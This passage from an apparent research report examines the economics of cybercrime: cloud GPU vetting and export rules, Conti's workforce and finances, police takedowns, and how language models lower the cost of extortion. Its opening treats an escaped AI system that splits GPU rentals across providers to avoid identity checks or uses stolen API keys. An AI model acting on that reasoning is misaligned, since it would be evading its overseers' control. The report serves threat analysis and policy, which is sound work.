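Small purchases of computing power would probably be hard to prevent, and large ones much easier. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) tracks posted prices at 75 providers, and a buyer who wants 64 H100s needs to find only one that doesn't vet its customers. Few providers can supply thousands of linked chips. They usually negotiate such deals directly with the customer, and during a shortage they can choose whom to sell to. A buyer could avoid them by renting 64 chips from each of 60 providers, which would be enough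 to run 60 copies of a model but poorly suited to training a new one.

The participants also assumed the system would have its own model to run. A system that escaped without a copy of its parameters would have to run a published model or use a stolen API key to query its former developer's models.

### Identity checks by cloud firms

Unlike banks, American cloud firms have had no general duty to verify who their customers are. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making them verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models. The proposal had not become a binding rule when the Biden administration left office a year later.

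Identity checks vary by seller and order size. Most cloud firms ask for a payment card, so a bank has usually checked the cardholder's identity even if the cloud firm hasn't. The bank's check is much weaker than one by the cloud firm itself, because a thief may use a stolen card or pay someone else to open the account. Some small providers accept cryptocurrency, so no bank is involved.

The US government now also regulates who may rent chips, but for a different purpose. Since 19 November 2026, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, has restricted chip rental by companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the bureau had previously treated renting out computing capacity as outside its export rules. Chinese companies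 that could not buy the best American chips could therefore rent them from data centres in other countries.

Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give such companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100s. At November prices, renting that many costs about $53,000 a day, or $19 million a year. The rule also requires chip suppliers to ask about a data centre's customers. If the data centre refuses to answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

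The rule might stop North Korea from spending its stolen cryptocurrency on thousands of rented chips, if the data centre discovers who is behind the order. It does little to stop an intruder who rents 39 chips, or a front company in an unlisted country with no known owner in a listed one. The rule depends on where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters, and a buyer needs only to give a plausible location.

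Stricter checks may also make stolen access more valuable. Sysdig found in 2024 that thieves were already selling AI access to people banned by AI companies and to customers in sanctioned countries. These buyers want to avoid an identity check as well as save money, so some would presumably pay more than the official price.

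## The staff and partners a criminal operation needs

An intruder who rents a few chips needs only one plausible customer name, but a ransomware business that runs for years also needs programmers, negotiators and managers. The fullest record of such a workforce is the internal chats of Conti, one of the largest ransomware groups of 2020 and 2021. A Ukrainian security researcher began publishing them on 27 February 2022, two days after Conti declared its support for the Russian government.

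*Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) studies the main set of 168,624 messages, which people using 463 aliases wrote between June 2020 and February 2022. The number of aliases overstates the staff because some people used several. A manager called Mango listed 81 people on one team, with a budget of $146,294 a month, or about $1,800 each. Krebs on Security (2022) reports that Mango counted 62 employees on 18 July 2021 and 87 on 30 July, and expected more. Mango's counts don't cover everyone. Emotet, malware that supplied Conti with infected computers, appears to have had more than 50 programmers of its own.

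### What the staff did

Most of the staff and partners in these criminal operations never broke into a computer themselves. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group* (2022) describes Conti's separate teams for recruitment, programming, testing, servers and negotiation, besides the hackers who spread through a victim's network. The table sorts these jobs, and some that other groups needed, by whether the worker can stay anonymous.

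| Kind of work | Jobs | What the worker needs besides skill |
|---|---|---|
| Programming and administration | Writing malware, disguising it from antivirus software, testing it, running servers, taking over a victim's network, hiring and paying staff | A computer and an alias |
| Negotiation and calls | Finding out what a victim can afford, bargaining over the ransom, phoning people to trick them | A convincing manner in the victim's language |
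| Work that needs a legal identity or a body | Opening accounts, buying from firms that vet customers, collecting cash, meeting buyers, stealing devices from homes | A real name or physical presence, and a willingness to risk arrest |

Nearly everyone on Mango's list seems to belong in the first row. The list has a main team of 52 people, 16 reverse engineers (who take software apart to see how it works) and only four people who researched victims. Conti's negotiators earned a commission of 0.5% to 1%, so a $1 million ransom brought them $5,000 to $10,000, a tiny fraction of an affiliate's share.

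Conti paid its employees in bitcoin, which left much of the identity work to them because each had to convert their own pay into ordinary money. Bitcoin addresses from the chats sent $4.3 million to the American exchange Gemini and $2.9 million to Binance. A payroll spreads part of the cash-out over dozens of people, each with a real name and a modest sum. An intruder who works alone pays no wages but has to find another way to move that money.

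Conti still needed outsiders for some purchases. Its testers wanted copies of the security products that its malware had to evade, but the makers did not want to sell to them. In at least one case, a third party bought the software for Conti and charged a large premium.

Other groups need people who work in person. The US Department of Justice has charged members of a ring that stole about $263 million in cryptocurrency. Its members hacked or bought databases, picked out wealthy targets and phoned them pretending to help secure their accounts. Launderers turned the coins into bulk cash, and burglars broke into homes to take hardware wallets, the small devices some owners use to store their private keys. According to The Record's *California man pleads guilty to RICO charges*, a 22-year-old member pleaded guilty after prosecutors accused him of buying homes and laundering money for the group.

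Cash couriers did similar work for two Russian-speaking laundering networks, Smart and TGR. The networks took in funds in one country, often as cash handed over in the street, and made the same value available in another, usually in cryptocurrency, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's NCA Disrupts Multibillion-Dollar Russian Money Launderers*. Drug gangs had cash they wanted to move and ransomware groups had cryptocurrency they wanted to spend, so the networks could swap one for the other, as long as somebody collected the cash. One organiser helped to launder $2.3 million of ransoms for Ryuk, the group that preceded Conti, according to Computer Weekly. OCCRP's *Crypto 'Laundromat' Tied to Russian Financial Sector and Cocaine Trade* reports that one British collector received a prison sentence of four years and four months.

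### Employees who did not know

Conti hired through criminal forums and ordinary Russian job sites. Its recruiters bought software that gave them unauthorised access to one site's collection of CVs, then emailed programmers directly. They complained about being swamped with unsuitable candidates. When Conti advertised jobs paying $2,000 a month on the forums, commenters accused it of recruiting galley slaves.

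Many recruits did not know who they were working for. One manager told an applicant that the company made software for penetration testers. A programmer called Zulas probably built the control system for the malware Trickbot. When he asked why his colleagues hid their identities, his manager said that the program was for analysing advertisements. Others wondered why they were paid in cryptocurrency and why nobody would name the firm.

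Stern, Conti's leader, told a colleague how the group kept people who didn't know at first that they were working for criminals. A programmer worked on one module without seeing the whole, and when he finally understood, Conti offered him a raise. By then nothing bad had happened to him, so only his conscience gave him a reason to leave. Stern implied that this usually worked, but Threatpost reports that staff tended to leave once they found out. Krebs on Security also describes high turnover, though it blames long hours, monotony and poor pay. The chats don't show how many left for each reason, but Conti clearly had to recruit constantly.

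### What the accounts show

The leak contained no accounting records, so Gray and colleagues rebuilt them from the 666 bitcoin addresses in the chats. They read the ten messages before and after each address to decide what it was for. Staff used the chats mainly to ask for pay and expenses, and only five of the addresses had received ransoms.

To find more ransoms, the team looked at how known payments moved. In 17 of 32 known Conti payments, the money split immediately between two wallets in an exact proportion, most often 20% and 80%, as the gang and the affiliate took their shares. The team then searched bitcoin's public ledger for addresses that met three conditions:

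- The address had sent money, directly or through others, to an address in the chats.
- Its money had split by an exact multiple of 5%.
- More than 99% of its funds had come from a reputable exchange, or from one unlabelled group of addresses that may belong to a firm that buys bitcoin for ransomware victims.

They found 75 such addresses, which had received $83.9 million. The team counted those that first received money before March 2020 as Ryuk's, because Ryuk's operators paused it that month and Conti appeared at about the same time.

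| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ransoms sent to addresses in the chats | $3.4 million |
| Ransoms already in a public database | $17.1 million |
| Likely Conti ransoms | $57.4 million |
| Likely Ryuk ransoms | $26.5 million |
| **Total income** | **$104.4 million** |
| Pay | $21.9 million |
| Addresses that received both pay and reimbursements | $5.4 million |
| Reimbursements | $3.8 million |
| **Total expenses** | **$31.2 million** |

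The income total includes the affiliates' shares, so the difference between the two totals isn't profit. If the gang kept 20% of every payment, it received about $21 million, less than it spent. It kept more than 20% of some payments, but the more likely explanation is that the ledger misses a lot of income. Nearly half of the known payments did not split in the way the method requires, and Chainalysis counted $180 million in payments to Conti in 2021 alone, 20% of which would be $36 million.

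The $21.9 million in expenses looks too high to be wages alone, since at $1,800 a month it would have paid about 600 people for the 20 months that the chats cover. Some of the money went to leaders such as Tramp, whose addresses received $1.2 million. Workers' addresses may also have received money from other sources. Threatpost cites another count from the leak, which puts spending on pay, bonuses, tools and services at about $6 million over 13 months.

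On these two counts, a year's expenses equalled between 3% and 10% of the ransoms Chainalysis traced in 2021. The largest payment Gray and colleagues found was $9.5 million, and a 20% cut of it would have paid Mango's whole team for 13 months.

Conti often paid even small bills late. Several times a week, someone in its chats asked for money to pay an overdue bill for servers or web addresses. In September 2020 a worker reported that the group had forgotten to renew a web address and so had probably lost control of infected computers, each of which could have led to a ransom.

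### Tedious work

A Conti manager called Bentley told a new tester that the job was monotonous but not difficult. Microsoft updated its antivirus software roughly every four hours, so the testers had to check after each update that it still missed their malware.

Collier, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, argue that this is typical. They held 11 interviews with people who ran booter websites and searched an archive of posts from 25 criminal forums and chat channels. The interviewees spent most of their time on maintenance and customer support. Forum moderators read hundreds of messages and abuse reports, some for no pay and others for about $20 a month.

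Boredom limits how long such services last. Few competent people are willing to manage a booter's servers, and when one of them leaves, the booter can quickly lose its customers. Collier and colleagues found that operators rarely automated the work, partly because they lacked the skill. Operators also had to start again whenever the lawful hosting and payment firms they relied on closed their accounts, which happened repeatedly. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a summary of the team's later paper, says that people leave this trade through burnout far more often than through the justice system.

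Booters and forums are at the low end of cybercrime, and people who agree to an interview may differ from those who don't. Conti's chats suggest that the finding also holds for a gang that collected millions. Gray and colleagues concluded that Conti's most important members were the managers who supervised the work, paid salaries and approved expenses.

### The labour behind a state operation

AI safety researchers have estimated that a large state operation against a government department or critical infrastructure takes at least 10,000 hours of skilled human labour. They started from the SolarWinds intrusion of 2020. Technology executives told the US Senate that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on it, but the executives' own companies had been among the victims and had reason to exaggerate. The researchers therefore assumed 200 people working 40-hour weeks for two months:

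*200 people × 40 hours × 8 weeks = 64,000 hours*

They separately guessed that setting up about 1,000 servers around the world would take at least 10,000 hours. This lower bound is an informed guess, and nobody has checked it against an attacker's own records. Collier and Clayton (2022) give another reason for caution in *A "sophisticated attack"?*, observing that reports describe almost every cybercrime as sophisticated, even very ordinary ones, because people have incentives to present them that way.

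Ten thousand hours is about five years of full-time work for one person, but Mango's 81 people, at 40 hours a week, would have worked that long in just over three weeks, for about $104,000 in pay. At the same rate, 64,000 hours would have cost less than $700,000. A state operation would cost more than this, since a programmer who can disguise malware can't necessarily find a way into a software supplier. Still, wages seem to be a smaller obstacle than finding people with rare skills who will keep quiet.

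### Partners who cheat

A criminal who works with others also risks being robbed by them. The dispute that led to The Gentlemen began, according to the security firm Halcyon, when an affiliate called hastalamuerte complained on the criminal forum RAMP on 22 July 2025 that Qilin owed him about $48,000. The SANS Institute reports that he said a ransom negotiation had "mysteriously disappeared". Two years earlier, a Qilin operator had said that victims paid the affiliate, who then passed on the group's share. That arrangement makes it hard for operators to keep an affiliate's money. But the operators also ran the website where affiliates bargained with victims, so they could presumably give a victim a different payment address.

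If the accusation is true, Qilin probably lost by it. An operator gains from cheating an affiliate only when:

*amount withheld > operator's share × ransoms the affiliate would still have brought in*

An operator that takes a 20% share of ransoms profits from withholding $48,000 from an affiliate only if that affiliate would have collected less than $240,000 in future ransoms. The Gentlemen later received $190,000 from a single victim. Infosecurity Magazine reported 383 attacks by The Gentlemen and 363 by Qilin in the third quarter of 2026.

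Nobody outside the two groups can say who was cheating whom. Halcyon dates the first signs of The Gentlemen to 17 July, five days before the complaint, and the security firm SOCRadar also thinks the move was already under way. An operator who expects an affiliate to leave has little future income to protect, so both sides may have had good reason to stop trusting each other. The quarrel then spread, and on 31 July a member of a competing group published login details for Qilin's affiliate website (Dissent, 2025, *Qilin Ransomware Affiliate Panel Login Credentials Exposed Online*).

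Gangs can reduce this kind of theft by splitting each ransom as soon as it arrives, so that neither side holds the other's money for long. But the exact proportions of the split then appear on the public ledger, and Gray and colleagues used those proportions to recognise Conti's income.

### Leaks and informers

People who work together under aliases have to write things down, and anyone who gets their messages can see how the whole business runs. In August 2021 a disgruntled affiliate of Conti posted the group's training manuals and some of its server addresses on a forum, and the larger leak followed half a year later. Krebs on Security reports that Conti also fired many employees at once on several occasions, as a precaution after security breaches, and then had to replace them.

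The risk grows with the number of people. If each member has a probability *p* of leaking in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* members does so is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each member has a 1% chance of causing a leak in a year, a group of nine has about a 9% chance of a leak that year, and a group of 81 has about a 56% chance. The 1% is only an illustration, but this growth in risk is why a gang might prefer to stay small.

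The Gentlemen appears to be much smaller than Conti was. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) found nine active accounts in a partial leak of the group's chats, although the group had listed about 332 victims in the first five months of 2026. It needs fewer people partly because it buys access from brokers. The administrator writes the ransomware, runs the servers, handles payouts and takes part in attacks himself. Affiliates work on victims in groups of two or three and divide their 90% share among themselves. Three people sharing equally would have received $57,000 each from the $190,000 ransom.

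Although the group is small, its internal data was stolen, and in May 2026 someone offered it for sale at $10,000 in bitcoin. It is still unclear from the leak who runs the group. Check Point Research thinks the administrator, zeta88, is very likely hastalamuerte, while the threat intelligence firm KELA (2026) interprets the chats as showing that hastalamuerte is an initial access broker.

Outsiders can also pay members to inform on the group. In May 2022 the US State Department offered $10 million for information that would identify or locate Conti's members, about 460 years' wages at the average pay on Mango's team. An underpaid tester may know only a few aliases, which limits what he can sell, but a manager who handles payments knows much more.

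Conti was in trouble before its chats became public. Stern stopped replying in mid-January 2022, staff reported problems with their pay, and a few days before the leak a colleague told everyone to take two or three months off. The group had dozens of programmers but depended on a few managers to pay them.

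## What police action does to criminal income

The identity for an intruder's income includes one term for police action, the expected loss from arrest and seizure. Police can also change most of the other terms, often more easily. For example, they can seize a server if the hosting firm cooperates, but they can arrest a suspect only in a country willing to detain them.

| Police action | What it does | Terms it changes |
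|---|---|---|
| Arrest | Removes skilled people and frightens others | Expected loss to police, number of victims |
| Seizing servers | Halts attacks until the gang rebuilds, and may yield keys that unlock victims' files | Number of victims, probability of payment, cost of tools |
| Seizing money | Takes past earnings and closes launderers | Expected loss to police, laundering cost |
| Sanctions | Make it illegal to pay a gang or sell it services | Probability of payment, cost of tools |
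| Exposure | Shows affiliates and victims that they can't trust the gang | Number of victims, share kept, probability of payment |

A gang's income is roughly its number of victims times the payment rate times the mean payment, so modest cuts to several of these compound. An operation that reduced all three by 20% would leave the gang with about half of its income.

### Operation Cronos

In 2023 LockBit accounted for a quarter of the victims named on ransomware leak sites, about twice its nearest rival's share, according to Computer Weekly's *A landscape forever altered* (2025). In February 2024 an international team led by Britain's National Crime Agency infiltrated the group's systems, copied its data, took control and locked the administrators out. The team obtained the control system that affiliates used to build and run attacks, the leak site, the source code, 1,000 decryption keys and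 records of 194 affiliates, according to the National Crime Agency's *Operation Cronos*. By May the investigators had more than 2,500 decryption keys.

The agency kept the leak site running for a week and used it to publish daily articles about how LockBit worked. Paul Foster, head of the agency's cybercrime unit, told Computer Weekly that the agency could have concentrated on the leader, the servers or mass arrests. Instead, it combined them in a planned sequence and publicised each step.

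In May 2024 the agency and its partners identified LockBit's leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian who had offered $10 million to anyone who could reveal his identity. The US charged him and offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. Britain, the US and Australia imposed sanctions on him.

By then LockBit had 69 active affiliates, 64% fewer than before, and its monthly attacks in the UK had fallen by 73%, according to the National Crime Agency. If the number of affiliates attacking British victims fell in the same proportion, each remaining affiliate was attacking about a quarter less often. The agency also judged the remaining affiliates less sophisticated. It was assessing its own operation, and these figures don't show how many former affiliates joined other gangs. But the effect in Britain lasted. In February 2025 Foster said there had been no known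 LockBit attack in the UK for more than four months, although the security firm Huntress was still seeing attacks elsewhere, mostly on governments and hospitals.

LockBit reappeared within about a week of the seizure. Its new leak site made it look busier than it was by listing old victims and claiming attacks that used other groups' ransomware. The chats and payments leaked in 2025 suggest it was earning only a small fraction of its former income.

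LockBit recovered further before declining again. It was one of four groups that together claimed 41% of all listed victims in the first quarter of 2026, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026*. It then posted fewer victims each quarter and had dropped out of the ten most active groups by the third. Researchers cited by Help Net Security suggest that affiliates who moved to rivals after Cronos had found new partners and saw no reason to return. That would make the drop a delayed effect of the police operation, but because LockBit had briefly returned to the top four, competition from groups such as The Gentlemen probably mattered too.

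### Where the affiliates went

The number of listed victims across all groups kept rising while LockBit struggled. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025* counted an average of about 420 victims a month in the middle two quarters of 2024 and about 535 a month in the same period of 2025. The third quarter of 2026 had 2,830 victims, or about 940 a month. Check Point's explanation is that police target the platforms and their administrators, while the affiliates who do the break-ins can move to another platform.

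The market sometimes consolidates, though. The ten largest groups claimed 56% of victims in the third quarter of 2025 and 71% in the first quarter of 2026, when the number of active groups fell from 85 to 71. Check Point describes a recurring pattern in which police disrupt some groups and the surviving groups recruit their affiliates. By the third quarter of 2026, the market had splintered again, into 117 groups.

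Some analysts credit the police with temporarily holding these numbers down. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2025* links a slight dip in listed victims that quarter to sustained law enforcement. Nord Security told Infosecurity Magazine that action against groups including LockBit and BlackCat reduced activity in 2025, and that the later rise shows the market stabilising. Check Point's counts were higher in 2025 than in 2024, so the claimed reduction can only mean that attacks would otherwise have risen faster, which is hard to test.

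### Operation Endgame and the arrests of autumn 2026

Operation Endgame, which began in May 2024, targets the suppliers of ransomware gangs. It goes after infostealers, botnets and other malware that criminals rent to get into victims' computers, so it should mainly affect the cost of access and the number of victims.

| Phase | Servers taken down | Domains seized or disabled | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
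| May 2024 | Over 100 | Over 2,000 | 4 arrests | – |
| May 2025 | About 300 | 650 | 20 arrest warrants | €3.5 million seized |
| November 2025 | Over 1,025 | 20 | 1 arrest | – |
| June 2026 | 326 servers and 142 domains targeted together | | – | €41 million flagged to restrict its use |

The figures for 2024 come from Fortune (2024) and those for May 2025 from Albanian Daily News' *Operation ENDGAME Strikes Again*, which puts all the money seized by then at €21.2 million. That equals about 3% of one year's traced ransoms, a much smaller share than an affiliate gives the operators. *End of the game for cybercrime infrastructure* (2025) reports that the main suspect behind the infostealer dismantled in November 2025 had access to more than 100,000 victims' cryptocurrency wallets. In June 2026 investigators recovered 27 million stolen logins, according to Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot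 Infection Special Report* (2026). Seizing a server alone would not stop thieves from using those logins, but warning the owners could.

Malware operators can rebuild after police action. TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* reports that DanaBot, which police took down in May 2025, was back six months later with new servers and new cryptocurrency wallets. Operation Endgame may have slowed the fall in the price of access, but it did not create a shortage. A shortage should have raised the price, yet the average that Darkweb IQ recorded kept falling.

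American and European authorities have also sanctioned or charged people behind "bulletproof" hosting firms, which rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints. The Record lists Aeza Group, Media Land, Zservers and Lolek Hosted among the hosting and laundering services they have targeted. These sanctions should raise a gang's costs, but hosting is a small expense for a gang that collects large ransoms, and nobody has published an estimate of the increase. Closing a laundering service could cost gangs more. In June 2026 police shut down AudiA6, a laundering service that investigators think had become a central hub for ransomware gangs. Police froze cryptocurrency worth €692,000, seized another €86,000, and confiscated 80 vehicles and several properties in Georgia, according to cash.ch's *Europol zerschlägt Geldwäsche-Dienst für Kryptowährungen*.

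In the autumn of 2026 police arrested suspected members of several groups, none of whom has been convicted. In September Dutch police arrested a 24-year-old linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, and Jordan reportedly detained another alleged member. On 1 October police in Spain arrested a 16-year-old suspected of running KillSec, a ransomware group that investigators connect to about 1,000 attacks since 2024, at least half of them successful. *Police disrupt KillSec ransomware, arrest suspected teenage leader* (Reddick, 2026) reports two more arrests, searches of eight houses in four countries and the seizure of five servers. Investigators say KillSec used AI to help build its infrastructure and find victims (Gulf News, *Police dismantle ransomware gang allegedly run by a 16-year-old*).

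In November Ukraine arrested four suspected leading members of a network accused of extorting $40.5 million from at least 28 companies. Police carried out 66 searches and found about $370,000 and €20,000 in cash, about 1% of that sum (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine exposes ransomware network extorting US oil, healthcare firms*). Investigators may find more in cryptocurrency, but most of the money was probably spent or hidden before the searches.

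### Studies of attack-for-hire takedowns

The best evidence on takedowns comes from the market for denial-of-service attacks, because researchers can count the attacks independently. Booters, the services that sell these attacks, often send small requests to badly configured servers with the victim's address faked as the sender's. The servers then send much larger replies to the victim. Researchers count the attacks by running decoy servers that record the requests.

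In December 2018 the FBI seized the addresses of 15 booters. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) compared traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers in the 30 and 40 days before the seizure with traffic in the same periods after it. Traffic to the servers that booters misuse fell sharply, in one case to about a quarter of its earlier level. But neither the traffic reaching victims nor the number of victims fell significantly. One booter was running at a new address within three days, and the researchers' old login still worked there.

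Another team studied the same seizure using decoy servers and found 32% fewer attacks worldwide for ten weeks. The effect varied by country, with no significant change in France, perhaps because French customers used French-language booters. The team had weekly counts from June 2016 to April 2019, so it could allow for a rising trend and seasonal changes. Kopp and colleagues had only four months of data, which included Christmas, and measured traffic instead of attacks on decoys.

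A larger operation followed in December 2022, when US, British and Dutch police targeted 48 booters, about half of those then working. In May 2023 they seized 13 more web addresses belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had already lost sites in December. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) compared four records of attacks: two networks of decoy servers, alerts from the security company Netscout, and the attack totals that booters publish. They fitted a statistical model to two years of weekly counts to estimate how far attacks fell below the level expected from the trend and season.

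| Police action | Effect on attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 15 booters, December 2018 (Kopp and colleagues) | No significant fall in traffic to victims | – |
| The same seizure, measured with decoy servers | 32% fewer attacks | 10 weeks |
| 48 booters, December 2022 (Vu and colleagues) | 20% to 40% fewer attacks | At most about 6 weeks |
| 11 booters, May 2023 (Vu and colleagues) | No clear effect | – |

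The estimate for December 2022 is probably an upper limit, because two of the four records also showed a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no such operation. None of these studies has a true control group, because police act on a worldwide market at once. The closest thing to one comes from a British campaign that bought search adverts from December 2017 to June 2018, warning people that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on Britain stopped growing during those months while attacks on the US kept rising. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, and the apparent effect disappeared soon after it ended.

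Seized booters did much worse than the market as a whole. Just over half of those seized in December 2022 returned, typically within a day, but their new sites had 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. All 11 seized in May 2023 returned. Customers apparently found other suppliers, and the two biggest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves of seizures. LockBit similarly lost most of its income for at least a year while its rivals grew.

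A 30% reduction lasting six weeks removes about 3.5% of a year's attacks:

*0.30 × (6 ÷ 52) ≈ 0.035*

Police would need almost nine such operations a year to keep attacks 30% lower, assuming each worked as well as the first. The second wave in 2023 suggests that later operations would work less well. The booters that returned were probably run by more determined people, who had also learned to replace a seized address faster.

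The fear of being identified may last longer than the fall in attacks that follows police action. British police set up fake booters, sites that pretended to sell denial-of-service attacks but showed a warning to anyone who registered. Forum members then began advising each other to stay away from such sites. Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest in these discussions than in similar ones five years earlier. Some booter operators put their software up for sale and left the business.

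### Moving crime or making it pay less

The simplest interpretation of these results is that takedowns move crime from one supplier to another. Foster said in early 2025 that the ransomware threat had "plateaued, but not decreased", which he considered good news because the threat had been growing quickly before Cronos.

The case that police reduced criminals' income is stronger if we measure money rather than incidents. Chainalysis' first count of ransoms was 26% lower for 2024 than for 2023. In FinCEN's bank reports, ransom payments fell 33% between the same two years while incidents fell only 2%, so the average payment reported fell from about $730,000 to about $500,000. BlackCat, whose payments had averaged about $1.1 million, shut down in March 2024, three months after the FBI disrupted it. If police removed the brands that could extract the largest ransoms, their affiliates might have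 kept attacking at the same rate under weaker brands and earned less from each victim.

One year's fall in ransoms is weak evidence that police action reduces criminal income. Ransoms also fell by 42% in 2022, two years before Cronos, then reached a record in 2023. In 2025, gangs claimed many more attacks but collected about as much money as the year before.

Chainalysis attributes part of this to better responses by victims and to regulators who discourage payment, according to The Record. Chainalysis also thinks that police action scattered the large gangs into smaller ones, some of which use poorly made ransomware that defenders can unlock. The police are partly responsible for that last effect, but the better responses and the pressure from regulators might have come without Cronos.

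Counts of claimed attacks also mislead when payment rates change, because gangs mostly name victims who have refused to pay. If gangs attack 1,000 companies and list every one that refuses, a fall in the payment rate from 50% to 25% raises the number listed from 500 to 750, with no extra attacks. Tim Mitchell of the security company Secureworks made the same point to Computer Weekly about the rise in listings after Cronos. A record number of listed victims can therefore coincide with falling income, and even partly result from it.

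There is good evidence that a well-publicised takedown ruins the brand it targets. The evidence that takedowns lowered total ransom income in 2024 is weaker, and the evidence that they have kept it down is weaker still.

### The chance of arrest

Nobody can calculate a general arrest rate for intruders, because nobody knows how many there are. The available figures cover groups that police had already investigated:

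| Group | Arrested | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| The Com, from January 2025 to early 2026 | 30 (17%) | 179 people fully or partly identified |
| Ukrainian ransomware network, November 2026 | 4 (15%) | At least 27 members |
| The same case, including the wider network | 4 (about 7%) | More than 60 people |

The Com is a loose network of mostly teenagers and young adults involved in intrusion, extortion and the abuse of children, according to Help Net Security's *Europol goes after The Com's ransomware and extortion networks* (2026). Police have presumably not identified many of its members, and most intruders belong to groups that nobody has investigated as closely. A typical intruder's chance of arrest in any given year is therefore probably well below these figures, though police may make further arrests from evidence they already have.

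An affiliate who looked only at money might not be put off by a much higher chance. Suppose that an affiliate has a 10% chance each year of a seven-year sentence, about what the access broker Aleksei Volkov received, and could otherwise earn $20,000 a year:

*0.10 × 7 × $20,000 = $14,000 a year*

That is less than the $22,800 that an affiliate could expect from a single victim in the second quarter of 2026, even using the median payment. The deterrent is larger than lost wages, because most people would give up far more than their wages to avoid seven years in prison. It also varies widely, because it depends more on a criminal's location than on their skill.

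Russia does not extradite its citizens, so Khoroshev can live there despite an American indictment. Volkov, who is from St. Petersburg, was arrested only after he travelled to Italy. British and American authorities have linked LockBit's leader to Maksim Yakubets of the gang Evil Corp, whose father-in-law is a former intelligence officer. Evil Corp may have taken instructions from Russian spy agencies, which suggests that the state can expect something in return for protection.

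Location affects how easily police can act against servers as well as people. Of the 49 booter addresses that police seized in December 2022, 88% were registered in the US, which made them easy to seize. Of the 13 seized in May 2023, 69% were registered there. The numbers are small, but the drop suggests that operators were moving away from American companies.

### Limits on an operator whom police cannot arrest

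If police can't reach an operator, the threat of arrest adds almost nothing to the operator's expected losses. A ban on paying ransoms, or a sanction that makes payment illegal, can still reduce the operator's income, because victims, insurers and negotiators mostly live in countries with working courts. Sanctions are less certain to work than bans, because a victim may not know that a new ransomware brand belongs to a sanctioned person.

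Payment companies can also cut criminals off from customers without any arrests. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the customers who had paid the large booter vDOS through PayPal switched to bitcoin, though the service probably remained profitable until police arrested its operators. Closing accounts works best when customers are paying a few dollars and won't bother with a less convenient payment method, but a company facing a ransom demand will hire someone to buy the cryptocurrency.

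Police can reach an operator through partners abroad. Former Conti members turned up in the Ukrainian case, in a network spanning eight jurisdictions, and launderers need property, vehicles and bank accounts that police can seize. Publishing a gang's records can also reduce its income, even if its leader is safe at home, because affiliates and victims may then refuse to deal with it. Cronos probably hurt LockBit most in this way. Someone who works alone and steals directly has no affiliates to lose and does not need victims' trust.

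North Korea's cryptocurrency thieves are close to that case. They do not need victims to agree to pay, and their government protects them from arrest. The remaining options are to freeze the coins before the thieves exchange them and to prosecute the brokers who buy them. Freezing worked far better after the Binance theft than after the Bybit theft.

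## What changes when AI agents do the work

Most intruders earn only what their victims agree to pay, and it takes time to find out what a particular victim would pay for. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models will make this work cheap enough to do for every victim. An AI agent, a language model that can run commands, read the results and choose its next step, can also do much of the break-in. Their argument starts from a simple equation:

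*value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit*

### Many victims or valuable ones

Criminals have usually had to choose between a high profit per victim and a large number of victims. Someone who spends a week studying each victim can attack about 50 a year. A program that encrypts every file it finds can attack a million, but it makes the same threat to all of them, as WannaCry did. An exploit costs the same however many victims it reaches, which pushes criminals towards large numbers. This cost also protects obscure software, because breaking into a program with 10,000 users costs less than breaking into one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less.

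A model can read each victim's files and fit the threat to what it finds. Carlini and colleagues tried several parts of such an attack on public data and test accounts:

| Test | Cost of the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding passwords in a company's emails | $60 to $100 | Over 600 passwords |
| Finding blackmail material in the same emails | Several thousand dollars | One extramarital affair |
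| Checking 680 recorded business calls | Up to $15 | Three that incriminated the company |
| Searching 200 little-used browser extensions for flaws | $270 | 19 real flaws, three of them serious |
| Sending $500 through a bank's website | $3 | All 18 steps completed |

The emails came from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. An older tool that companies use to spot leaked secrets searched them for about $1.50. It found just over 300 passwords, and nearly a third of what it flagged was wrong, while the model was right more than 95% of the time. In emails translated into Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, the older tool found only 21 passwords, but the model's count varied by no more than 6% across languages. People emailed passwords more freely in Enron's day, so the comparison between the tools is more useful than the counts.

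Carlini and colleagues calculate that the model is worth its extra cost if a password sells for more than about 40 cents. The median asking price for a single stolen account was $7, but each extra login added only five cents to the price of an infected computer on Genesis Market. The model therefore paid off only for passwords that buyers wanted.

Blackmail was further from being profitable. Coveware reports that 15% of companies pay after thieves steal their data. If the person having the affair were as likely to pay and the search cost $3,000, a blackmailer would need a payment of more than $20,000 to make a profit on average.

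Prices have fallen since those tests. Reading the same text cost a third as much with GPT-5 nano, which OpenAI released in August 2025, as with GPT-4o mini, one of the models in the password test. The search would have cost around $30 with GPT-5 nano if reading the emails made up most of the bill. A criminal who uses a stolen API key pays nothing, but gives up the chance to sell the access.

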